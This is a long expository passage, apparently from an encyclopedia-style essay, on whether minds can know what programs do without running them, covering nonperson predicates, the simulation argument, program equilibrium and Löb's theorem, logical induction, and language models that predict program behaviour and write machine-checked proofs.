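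jacob_cannell thought the same method would work on people. With a perfect simulation of rhollerith and enough computation, he could try out millions of possible posts and find the one that would convince him. But this is no longer a single-run question, and neither is the chess plan. In both cases he is looking for an input that leads to a desired result, and running the copy finds one only by trial and error. Reasoning could in principle rule out many inputs at once, as it does with the formulas that describe every possible run of a program. It may also fail to help, as with the login program whose password nobody can work out from the code.

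### A program that nobody had run

To show that he could know what a program does without running it, rhollerith posted one that he had never run. He wrote it in Scheme, a programming language descended from Lisp:

```
(define (sum list)
  (cond ((equal '() list) 0)
        (#t (+ (car list) (sum (cdr list))))))
```

rhollerith intended the program to add up a list of numbers. `cond` introduces a series of cases, and the program uses the first one whose condition is true. If the list is empty, written `'()` in Scheme, the sum is 0. The second condition is `#t`, or "true", so for every other list the sum is the first item, `(car list)`, plus the sum of the remaining items, `(cdr list)`. For the list 3, 5, 9, the program should compute 3 + (5 + (9 + 0)) = 17. He offered $10 to anyone who could pick an input that made it fail to halt or fail to do what he had said.

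A commenter called wnoise suggested a circular list. Scheme stores a list as a chain of pairs, each containing an item and a pointer to the next pair. The last pointer leads to the empty list, but a programmer can change it to lead back to the first pair. The program then never reaches the empty list and goes on until the computer runs out of memory. rhollerith conceded the point, but added that nobody could have met his challenge if he had specified a version of Scheme without circular lists. The Scheme standard defines a list as a finite chain that ends in the empty list, so a circular one isn't strictly a list, but the challenge allowed any input.

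The program also contains a simpler error. It tests for equality with `equal`, a name from the related language Common Lisp. Scheme's test is `equal?`, and the Scheme standard doesn't define `equal`. Many Scheme systems will still accept the definition of `sum`, because they look up the names in it only when it is called. But `sum` begins by calling `equal`, so it stops with an error on every input, even the empty list, unless somebody has separately defined `equal`. Neither rhollerith nor wnoise mentioned this mistake.

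With the question mark added, the program is easy to prove correct. It gives the right sum for the empty list. If it gives the right sum for every list of *k* numbers, it also does so for every list of *k* + 1 numbers, because it adds the first number to the sum of the other *k*. It is therefore right for every finite list, if the computer has enough memory and does exact arithmetic. For the list 0.1, 0.2, a typical Scheme system prints 0.30000000000000004, because it stores these fractions approximately.

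rhollerith later argued that he and wnoise had shown that an agent can create and understand programs without running them. The missing question mark suggests the opposite, at least for people who rely on careful reading. A run on any list at all would have exposed the error immediately.

Running the program would have helped much less with the circular list. A tester who tried only ordinary lists would never have found the problem, and wnoise found it just by thinking. Other methods can also catch an undefined name. Many programming tools check for one before a program starts, and a machine-checked proof would have failed at the first condition because the checker would have had no definition of `equal`. rhollerith had used no such tools, and he stressed that he hadn't formally verified anything. A superintelligence would presumably not forget a question mark, but if it makes subtler mistakes,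 it will need some way to check its own reasoning.

### Testing for minds without running them

The dispute had a moral side because simulated agents might be conscious. A commenter brought up the "nonperson predicate", a test Yudkowsky had proposed in 2008. The test may fail to identify some nonpersons, but it must never classify a person as "not a person".

Such a test doesn't require a full theory of what a person is. The same commenter compared it to a program that checks whether simulated flight paths might be those of real birds. The program could rule out every path made up only of right-angled turns and return "possible" for the rest, without containing any information about birds.

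The test has to clear enough programs to be useful, and this is hard to achieve. In *Nonperson predicate*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a test that clears only rocks. It makes no dangerous mistakes, but nobody could build an AI from what it clears. An AI that deals with people needs a test that clears fairly good models of people.

Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI safety, describes two obstacles. The first is that no test can safely clear a whole class of programs that can carry out any computation. Even models of bodies moving under gravity could be unsafe as a class, because an enormous system of such bodies might encode a computer that encodes a person, though a strict limit on the size of the models might solve this particular problem. The second is that an AI barred from using its best model of a person will look for the next best one, which is unusually likely to be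 a person that the test wrongly clears.

The test must also not create a mind while examining a program, so it can't run the program to see whether it is conscious. Butnaru, commenting on Arbital's article, noticed that a sufficiently complex analysis might create a person even without running the program, and even if the program contained no person. According to *Computation Hazards*, a 2012 LessWrong post, this could happen, for example, if the test modeled a person to compare the program with. So one would have to check the test before using it, check that check, and so on.

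This regress ends if some test is so simple that people can see it is harmless whatever program it examines. A test that only measures a program's length and looks for loops would qualify, though it would clear only very simple programs. People must determine whether a test is harmless on all inputs before they first run it, so they can do so only by reasoning.

A commenter on the 2008 essay suggested leaving the whole problem to the AI. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. The plan is therefore safe only if rhollerith's claim is true of minds.

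jacob_cannell rejected the idea of a nonperson predicate. He thought that the concept of a person has no fixed boundary, and that it was folly to expect far more intelligent minds to cripple themselves because of our moral concerns. In his view, accurate simulation is necessary for very high intelligence, so evolution would eventually eliminate any ethics that forbids it. If rhollerith was right, such a ban would cost a superintelligence very little, and competition would give it little reason to break the ban.

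Even so, rhollerith's claim would not rule out what Bostrom calls mindcrime. Arbital notes that an efficient model might work with probabilities for many possible people at once, without ever representing one specific person. Such a model might still do enough of the same computations to be conscious. Parts of the AI itself might also be conscious. For example, the most efficient program for allocating a computer's memory might be a small self-aware agent. The AI would run that program to use it, not to find out what it does, so rhollerith's prediction doesn't apply.

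*Computation Hazards* also warned that searching a vast number of programs might create conscious beings by accident. As with a brute-force AIXI search, this is unlikely, because there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of just 1,000 bits, and jacob_cannell estimated that a human mind contains about 10¹⁵ bits. A much shorter program could still produce a person if it simulated the laws of physics for long enough, but a blind search would be unlikely to find and run one. The main danger therefore comes from models of people that an AI builds deliberately.

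A commenter in *Seq Rerun Nonperson Predicates*, a later discussion of the essay, argued that the deaths of trillions of simulated people would be nothing compared with the good that humanity would lose by waiting even a second to consider the problem. The argument assumes that the future will be enormous and that such losses can be added up across lives.

### The simulation argument

jacob_cannell's post was mainly about whether we live in a simulation ourselves. In 2003 Bostrom had argued that at least one of these statements is true:

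- Almost all civilisations at our level die out before they are able to simulate people like us in detail.
- Almost no civilisations that are able to do this run many simulations of people like their ancestors.
- We almost certainly live in a simulation.

Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations that become able to run such simulations, *q* the fraction of those that choose to, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

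*pqN* / (*pqN* + 1)

For example, if *p* is 1%, *q* is 10% and *N* is a million, then *pqN* is 1,000 and 99.9% of such people are simulated. Bostrom argued that if we have no evidence that we are among the other 0.1%, we should be about 99.9% confident that we are simulated.

Bostrom left it open how many civilisations would want to run these simulations. jacob_cannell thought that AIXI had settled this, because every advanced mind would run them just by thinking, which would make *q* equal to 1. If rhollerith was right, there would be far fewer simulations, but the simulated share falls below one half only if *pqN* is less than 1. With *p* at 1%, the civilisations able to run such simulations would have to run fewer than 100 each on average, counting those that run none. One civilisation that ran billions could keep the average above 100 even if millions of others ran none.

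rhollerith's reasons also apply only to simulations that somebody runs to find something out, such as those of jacob_cannell's galactic planners. A civilisation might simulate its ancestors for entertainment, or to give them another life, and would then have no use for a cheaper way to predict what they do. A moral ban on simulating conscious beings would cover these cases too. One commenter pointed out that if it is wrong to simulate a world like ours, and if our own civilisation ends up acting accordingly, then a civilisation with a past like ours probably did the same and isn't simulating us.

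## Agents that predict other agents by proof or by simulation, 2013 to 2025

jacob_cannell's plan for beating rhollerith's chess program works only if the rival isn't doing the same to him. Suppose that program *A* chooses a move by running *B*, and *B* chooses by running *A*. *A* then starts a copy of *B*, which starts a copy of *A*, which starts another copy of *B*, and neither program ever moves. Faster hardware wouldn't help. A finished run of *A* would contain a whole run of *B* plus some steps of its own, so *A* would take more steps than *B*, and by the same reasoning *B* would take more steps than *A*.

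rhollerith expected that advanced agents wouldn't simulate each other. But proofs also seem to go in circles when each agent's choice depends on what it can prove about the other. Researchers have found ways out of the circle by proof and by simulation, mostly for one very simple game.

### Programs that read each other's text

The game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld described to Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, each of two players either defects by taking $1 or cooperates by having $3 given to the other. Defecting earns a player an extra dollar whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own money both defect and get $1 each. If both cooperated, they would get $3 each.

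In a program game, the players submit programs that choose for them, and each program receives the other's text before it chooses. Several authors since the 1980s have proposed the same program, now known as CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, both get $3. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most $1, so neither can gain by switching alone.

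In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named such a stable pair of programs a program equilibrium. He proved that programs that compare texts can sustain any outcome the players could reach by independent choices, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player, which is $1 in this game. For example, one player could cooperate every time and the other only 60% of the time. The first would average $1.80 and the second $3.40.

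CliqueBot predicts its opponent without running it, but it recognises only exact copies of itself, so one extra space in the opponent's code makes CliqueBot defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) looked for a program that responds to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

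The program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if one exists, and defects otherwise. The proof must start from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic. Arithmetic can express statements about programs because one can encode any text as a number. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

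It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each looks for a proof about the other's search, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent. The answer follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if the axioms prove "if □φ, then φ", they also prove φ, where □φ means that φ has a proof from the axioms.

People who trust the axioms believe that, for every statement φ, if the axioms prove φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove this only for statements that they already prove. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is "0 = 1", since axioms that proved their own consistency would also prove that 0 = 1.

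To prove Löb's theorem, assume that the axioms prove "if □φ, then φ".

1. Construct a sentence *L* that says "if *L* has a proof, then φ". A sentence can refer to itself like this, much as a program can contain its own text.
2. Suppose that *L* has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the axioms also prove that *L* has one. Together with *L* itself, this gives a proof of φ.
3. Step 2 uses nothing beyond the axioms, so they prove "if *L* has a proof, then □φ". Combined with the assumption, this yields "if *L* has a proof, then φ", which is *L*.
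4. So *L* does have a proof, and by step 2, φ has one too.

Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would contain a proof of each part, so each FairBot would find the proof it needs and cooperate. The axioms can establish this from the text of the programs, so they prove "if □(*A* and *B*), then *A* and *B*". By Löb's theorem, they prove "*A* and *B*". The proof each FairBot is looking for therefore exists, and both cooperate.

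Vladimir Slepnev first found this result, in an unpublished draft. The proof avoids the regress because it never follows either search step by step. The result also holds for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some that use different axioms.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect and take the extra dollar. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires, before it cooperates, a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this additional proof, it uses an extra axiom, that the Peano axioms are consistent. FairBot defects against such a program only because there is no proof of the false statement that the program cooperates, and by Gödel's theorem the Peano axioms alone can't establish that there is none.

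FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a family of agents that act only on what they can prove about other agents' choices. Barasz and colleagues showed how to use the definitions of any two such agents to work out how they will play against each other, and two of the researchers wrote a program that does this. The program doesn't carry out either agent's search for proofs, so agents in this family can be predicted without running them.

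### Searches with a limit

FairBot's search has no limit, so it would never end if there were no proof to find. The AI researcher Andrew Critch studied a version that considers only proofs of up to *k* symbols. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two such FairBots both defect if *k* is too small for any useful proof, and both cooperate if *k* is large enough, even if *k* is different for each.

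How large *k* must be is an open question, which Levine (2026) recommends to mathematicians in *Math for AI safety*. The answer matters because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with *k*. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 symbols, and a plain search would have to try them all before concluding that none is a proof. A programmer could have FairBot try the argument from Löb's theorem first, which would let it cooperate quickly with other FairBots, but it might still take impossibly long to defect.

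People can sometimes predict the result of such a search even when nobody could finish running it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when the limited FairBot, which they call DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), plays its mirror image, CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). The outcome had been an open problem since 2022. Their solution uses a proof system that treats "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically, so that swapping them throughout any proof gives another proof of the same length.

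DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout such a proof turns it into a proof that DupocBot defects, which is what CupodBot looks for, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate despite a proof that it defects, which is impossible if the system proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This holds for every search limit *k*, including values for which the search would outlast the universe. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean.

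The example also shows a limitation of agents that rely on proof. CupodBot cooperates, and the researchers know this, but DupocBot can't find a proof of it within its own limit.

### A small chance of not looking

Simulation can also avoid the regress. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that cooperates without running a simulation with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and does whatever the simulated opponent does.

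When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one of them happens to cooperate outright. The one above copies it, the next copies that, and so on up to the programs that are actually playing, so both always cooperate. Let *E* be the expected number of simulations below a given program. With probability ε there are none, and otherwise there is one plus all those below it, so

*E* = (1 − ε)(1 + *E*), which gives *E* = (1 − ε)/ε.

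If ε is 1%, a program goes through 99 simulations on average. If ε is 0.1%, it goes through 999.

A smaller ε gives better protection, because the program gives an unconditional defector $3 with probability ε and otherwise defects. An opponent who defects with probability *q* gains *q* dollars on average but loses 3(1 − ε)*q*, because the program copies the defection unless it cooperates outright. With these payoffs, defecting therefore loses the opponent money on average if ε is below two thirds. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, though the program's earlier rounds happen only in simulation.

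Filan objected that going back and forth like this is wasteful, since nothing changes from one level to the next. Oesterheld agreed, and suggested that a compiler could analyse the two programs beforehand. It would find that the program at the lowest level cooperates and every level above copies it, so it could output "cooperate" without simulating anything.

### What proof and simulation require

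The main advantage of simulation is that an agent doesn't have to understand its opponent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a program such as a large neural network, but an agent can still run it. Oesterheld's program is also easy to write, whereas FairBot needs a general search for proofs.

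The two methods can work together. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) examined whether programs that use different methods cooperate with each other, and he later explained a simple case to Filan. Suppose one program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too", and its opponent is Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates outright or copies what the other program does. The proof is easy, so the first program cooperates. Oesterheld's program then cooperates too, although it may have to run the first program's proof search to find out what that program does. Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof "two sides of the same coin", since a finished simulation is a proof of what the program does.

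A simulation shows what a program does in a single case. If an agent can only try its opponent on test inputs, the opponent's designer can make it behave well on those inputs and differently on all others. An agent that can't read its opponent's source code must therefore give the simulated program the same kind of input as in the real game, with no sign that it is in a simulation.

Simulation has a further problem with three players. Suppose each program stops outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. The process ends if the first program stops outright or if both of the simulations it starts end, so the probability *f* that it ever ends satisfies *f* = ε + (1 − ε)*f*². For ε below one half, the correct solution is *f* = ε/(1 − ε). If ε is 1%, a program has only about a 1% chance of ever making a choice.

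Cooper and colleagues fixed this by having each program first draw a random stage number. A program at stage 0 acts at once, and a program at a later stage simulates the others only at earlier stages, which it can do because it controls the random numbers they receive. Every chain of simulations then ends, but when ε is small, the number of simulations still grows so fast with the stage number that the expected running time is infinite. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store and reuse results, as Hashlife does, the expected time is finite and grows no faster than some power of 1/ε.

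With a shared source of random numbers, these programs can sustain any outcome in which every player gets more than the others could hold that player to. Without one, they can't sustain all of these outcomes, and Cooper and colleagues proved that this limit applies to essentially any program that uses the other programs' texts only to run them. In their example, three pirates with 30 gold pieces get 10 each if all cooperate. If one pirate tries to take more, he gets 14, unless the other two each hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Both of the others therefore have to notice the defection. But without shared random numbers they draw their stages separately, and a program can detect only what another would do at an earlier stage than its own. A pirate who defects only at late stages goes unpunished often enough to profit.

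Tennenholtz's programs can keep all three pirates honest because they compare the text of each other's code. Programs that only simulate each other can't do this, however much they simulate, unless the pirates share a source of random numbers.

### Approving a smarter successor

In Good's intelligence explosion, each machine designs a better one, so it has to judge a program more capable than itself. In a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Soares call such reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. They argue that an agent has to reason abstractly about its smarter successors, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are.

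Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers decided to run it without knowing what moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply. They knew how it searched through possible continuations of the game, and concluded from this that it was trying to win and was good at it.

The designer could learn a little by running the successor on trial problems. A run shows what a program does in a particular situation even if nobody could have thought of that action, so this works for programs much cleverer than the designer. But each run takes as much computation as the successor's own thinking, and the designer can't list in advance every situation the successor will face. The designer may also be unable to tell whether a choice is good. Somebody who sees one of Deep Blue's moves usually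 can't tell whether it is better than the alternatives without being a stronger player than Deep Blue. In chess, one can play many games and count the wins, but a designer can't rely on repeated trials when a single bad decision may be irreversible.

An abstract argument about the successor's method covers all situations at once. This is close to rhollerith's idea of predicting agents with causal models. The argument still has to be sound, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that require proof.

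### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building similar agents, which in turn approve building more, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In the simplest case, an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. The agent aims to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.

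Suppose an agent wants to build a successor that will do whatever it can prove to be safe. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that anything the successor proves safe really is safe. That means proving "if φ is provable, then φ" for every statement φ of the form "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, the agent can do this only for statements that it can already prove. It would have to prove all of the successor's future actions safe in advance, which would leave little reason to build the successor.

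The agent could instead build a successor that uses weaker axioms, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each successor would have to do the same, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

Running the successor doesn't remove the obstacle, because the missing statement is about everything the successor might ever prove. Greater intelligence doesn't remove it either, because Löb's theorem applies to all consistent axioms that include basic arithmetic. The same theorem helps FairBot because FairBot needs only one statement, about what two particular programs do, to follow from the statement's own provability.

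The obstacle arises because the agent demands proof. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, noted in 2013 that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched the first basic results about when such agents will preserve their own properties in their successors. But such an agent needs a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs do.

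### A market in unproved statements

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about the result of a calculation someone hasn't done yet. Imagine a program that prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. The answer follows from the definition of π, so the theory requires anyone who is certain of the basic facts of arithmetic to be certain of the answer too, even if they haven't worked it out. But most people would put the probability at 50% and revise it after doing the calculation.

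*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Every day, a slow but reliable process publishes more theorems, and traders buy and sell at the current prices. The traders are computer programs that must work out their trades in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the day's number. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

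Some statements are never proved or disproved, so their shares never pay out. The market therefore values a trader's shares under every combination of true and false that the theorems published so far allow. For example, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if the process has shown that two statements can't both be true, one share in each is worth at most $1 in total.

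For example, suppose a program always prints an even number, but running it on input *n* takes an enormous number of steps. On each day *n*, a trader can buy a share in "the output for input *n* is even" if it costs less than 90 cents. Each share turns out to be worth $1, so the trader gains at least 10 cents on each. If the price kept falling below 90 cents, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor rules this out, so the price must stay above 90 cents from some day onward. The same argument works for 99 cents. The market thus predicts an even result long before anyone could have finished the run. If nobody can find a quick way to predict the digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents.

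Garrabrant and colleagues also proved three theorems about whether programs stop. Each is about an endless list of programs and inputs that a fast algorithm can write out:

- If every program on the list stops, the price on day *n* of "the *n*th program stops" approaches $1, however long the runs take.
- If there is a proof for each program that it never stops, that price approaches 0.
- If none of the programs ever stops, but perhaps without any proof of this, the price of "the *n*th program stops within *f*(*n*) steps" approaches 0, for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows.

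None of this contradicts the halting theorem, because the prices only have to be right in the long run, and the price for any particular program may be wrong. For programs that run forever without any proof that they do, the third theorem guarantees only that the market will eventually put a low price on their stopping within a stated time.

Like the odds for Antihydra, a logical inductor's price for an unfinished computation is an estimate rather than a proof or a run. But to learn that the outputs are even, the market needs the theorem process to keep settling earlier cases, and for an unfamiliar program that process may have to work through the program's steps. The market then saves later runs by learning from earlier ones.

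Logical inductors also avoid the worst of the Löbian obstacle. They come to trust their own future probabilities more than their present ones, without the paradoxes that arise when axioms assert their own soundness. Trusting a separately designed successor is a further step. Levine suggests that an agent that meets an unfamiliar program, and has to act before it has found a proof, could use the probability that a logical inductor assigns to "my opponent will cooperate".

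Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that produces suitable prices, but no real agent could run it in time, and they call it "ultimately impractical". Each day it adds more traders from a list of all possible traders, combines their trades, and searches for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain. To limit the traders' losses, it must also consider every way of marking statements true or false that the published theorems allow, and for 100 unrelated statements there are about 10³⁰ ways. The algorithm also doesn't concentrate on the statements that matter for a decision, and there is no useful limit on how many days its prices may take to become accurate.

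## Language models that predict and prove what code does, 2014 to 2026

Logical inductors learn to predict what programs do from the results of earlier ones, but they are far too slow to use. Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, can make similar predictions on real hardware. They can also write proofs about programs, and a separate program can check those proofs.

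### Predicting a program's output

In 2014 Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained a neural network to read short Python programs one character at a time and predict what they print. One program started with 8,584, added 920 eight times, then added 1,500 and 7,567, so the answer was 25,011. They used only programs that can be worked out in a single pass with little memory, so none had nested loops. On plain addition, the network reached 99% accuracy with nine-digit numbers, although the researchers gave it the correct earlier digits each time it predicted the next one.

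Ten years later, Alex Gu and colleagues published CRUXEval, a test based on 800 short Python functions. In one part, a model must predict a function's output for a given input. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 81% right when it wrote out its reasoning first. By September 2025, Meta's Code World Model, which was much smaller than the leading models of the time, had scored 94.3%, according to *CWM* (2025).

When a model writes down the value of every variable after every line, it is still running the program, but slowly, with occasional mistakes, and with far more computation than an ordinary processor needs. The Code World Model has 32 billion parameters and performs roughly 64 billion arithmetic operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. An ordinary processor could run one of these short functions many thousands of times with that much computation.

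A model that answers at once does less computation. The amount depends on the length of the program's text, and a short program can run for a very long time. The time hierarchy theorem implies that such a model can't be right about every program. It may still be right about most programs people write, which often resemble earlier ones.

Meta's researchers thought that text alone teaches a model what code looks like but doesn't teach it well enough what code does, so they trained the Code World Model on recordings of running programs. They collected more than 120 million Python functions, ran them on generated inputs, and recorded their variables before and after each line. The model learned to predict the next values from the code and the earlier values. The researchers also added similar recordings of programming contest solutions and of software projects' own tests.

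When this model predicts the result of a new program without running it, the prediction depends on runs of other programs. This is compatible with rhollerith's claim, which was about the program or design that a superintelligence wants to understand. But it suggests that a mind that predicts this way would first need somebody to run a great many programs.

The researchers hope to extend the model into a "neural debugger" that could jump to a later point in a run or work out which input leads to a chosen state. For now, the model also uses its predictions alongside actual runs. In one example, it wrote a solution to a contest problem, predicted the solution's outputs for some inputs, and compared the predictions with the results of running the code.

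### Does the program always halt?

Whether a program always halts is a question about all its possible inputs. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for verification tools. About 66% of the programs halt on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one. Half are longer than about 6,000 tokens. Neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's theorem rules out a perfect score on a finite list of programs.

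The competition's scoring heavily penalises wrong answers:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Always halts", correct | 2 |
| "Can run forever", correct and with valid evidence | 1 |
| "Can run forever", correct but without valid evidence | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Can run forever", wrong | −16 |
| "Always halts", wrong | −32 |

One wrong "always halts" cancels out sixteen correct ones, so it pays to give that answer only if one is more than 94% sure.

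Sultan and colleagues therefore took ten answers from a model for each program and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. With this rule, GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448. Only PROTON, the specialised tool that won the competition, did better. The Code World Model scored 3,129, just behind the tool in second place. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, scored 546, and −5,145 when the researchers used single answers. The scores aren't adjusted for computing resources. The tools had 15 minutes on four processor cores for each program, while the models ran on much more powerful hardware.

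Another measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's verdicts of a given kind that are right with the share of programs of that kind that it identifies. A perfect score is 1. With single answers, GPT-5 got 0.98 for programs that always halt and 0.97 for those that can run forever, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0.98 and 0.96. Requiring all answers to agree lowered Claude's scores to 0.94 and 0.89, because "unknown" counts as a mistake in F1.

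The models were much worse at justifying their verdicts. For a program that can run forever, they had to supply a witness, which is a diagram of the program's states containing a cycle that the program can repeat forever. For example, if a loop repeats whenever a variable is 0 and never changes that variable, the witness must include a path that reaches the loop with the variable at 0. An existing tool then checked whether the program could follow the path. Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "can run forever" verdicts and 40.7% of Claude's came with a valid witness. Most of the rejected witnesses had the right format but described something the program couldn't do.

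This weakness hardly affected the scores, because correctly answering "always halts" earns two points without any evidence, and about two thirds of the programs always halt. About four fifths of the available points therefore require no proof, before the competition adjusts for the sizes of its categories.

The missing evidence matters much more to someone who has to rely on the verdicts. Suppose a model examines 1,000 programs and gets 20 wrong. Without reasons that can be checked, the only way to find the 20 is to examine the programs again by some other method. A valid witness is conclusive even if it comes from a model that is usually wrong. A verdict alone is more like the odds for Antihydra, which may be excellent but prove nothing. The verdict is also harder to assess than those odds, because anyone can examine the coin-toss assumption behind them, but nobody knows exactly what a language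 model's verdict depends on.

Some of the trouble may come from the diagrams. Sultan and colleagues instead asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a formula describing exactly which inputs make a program run forever, such as "*x* is negative and *y* is 0". On 40 short programs with at most two unknown inputs, it was right on the first try 87% of the time, compared with 80% for diagrams of the same programs. On another 40, whose conditions involved products or squares, it got 77%.

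Scores also fell as programs became longer. The researchers don't claim that length is the cause, since longer programs also tend to be more complicated. GPT-5 made most of its mistakes on programs that do several things at once, and almost none on ordinary loops and recursion. Renaming the functions and variables made no difference, which is some evidence that the models were not just reproducing memorized answers.

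GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models are much better at a related task that also demands evidence. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known bugs in widely used software, such as the database SQLite. The models received the old source code and had to submit an input for which the old and corrected versions give different results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 on five and Claude Mythos 5.2 on fifteen. The newer models had probably read about some of the bugs, because they could recall most of those published up to 2024 without seeing any code. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on none, Opus 4.5 on one and Mythos 5.2 on five.

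### Proofs for 123 libraries

A proof checker makes it possible to get reliable results from an unreliable model. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again. An accepted proof from a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is as trustworthy as one from a model that always succeeds, though it takes more computation to produce.

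At first the models needed a lot of help. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage it. In July 2025, engineers at a blockchain company spent four person-weeks proving by hand that every transaction their system accepts can pay its fees. About a year later, the company estimated on its blog, category.xyz, that AI agents could do more than 95% of that proof and reduce the human work to less than a week.

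In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced a much larger project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests such code by fuzzing, which means running it on a stream of generated inputs to check for crashes.

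A fuzz test contains most of a specification, because it defines how to call the library and what counts as a failure. Claude converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications (РБК-Украина, *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*) and then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test calls a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could not cover all of these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

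The proofs are about compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq) verified them.

In some libraries the property was false. Claude then fixed the bug and proved the property for the new version. Several of these bugs had survived years of testing. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzz tests seldom try anything that large because each run would take too long, and testers had missed the error in Java's binary search for a similar reason. In another library, a counter could fall below zero during decompression, which could make the program write outside the memory set aside for the result. A third bug depended on the order in which a program used its open files.

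These proofs are far longer than the ones people have written by hand. Claude wrote about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A typical proof was 600,000 lines long, three times the length of seL4's, which took people about 20 person-years. By comparison, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proof of the CompCert compiler at eight lines for each line of the program. Nobody will read Claude's proofs, but length matters much less when a model writes them and a computer checks them.

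However, the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is specified to do, while Claude's proofs show only that the code doesn't fail in certain ways. A decompression library that always returned an empty file would satisfy the property Claude proved. Claude's proofs also assume a simplified model of the Linux operating system and cover only programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V processors. Most computers and phones have other processors, which need different machine code.

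This is still the best evidence so far for rhollerith's view of verification. He expected a superintelligence to prove things about programs it came across, and people wrote these libraries without proof in mind. Existing AI can prove simple properties of ordinary software, and it found errors that enormous numbers of runs had missed.

### What the proof is about

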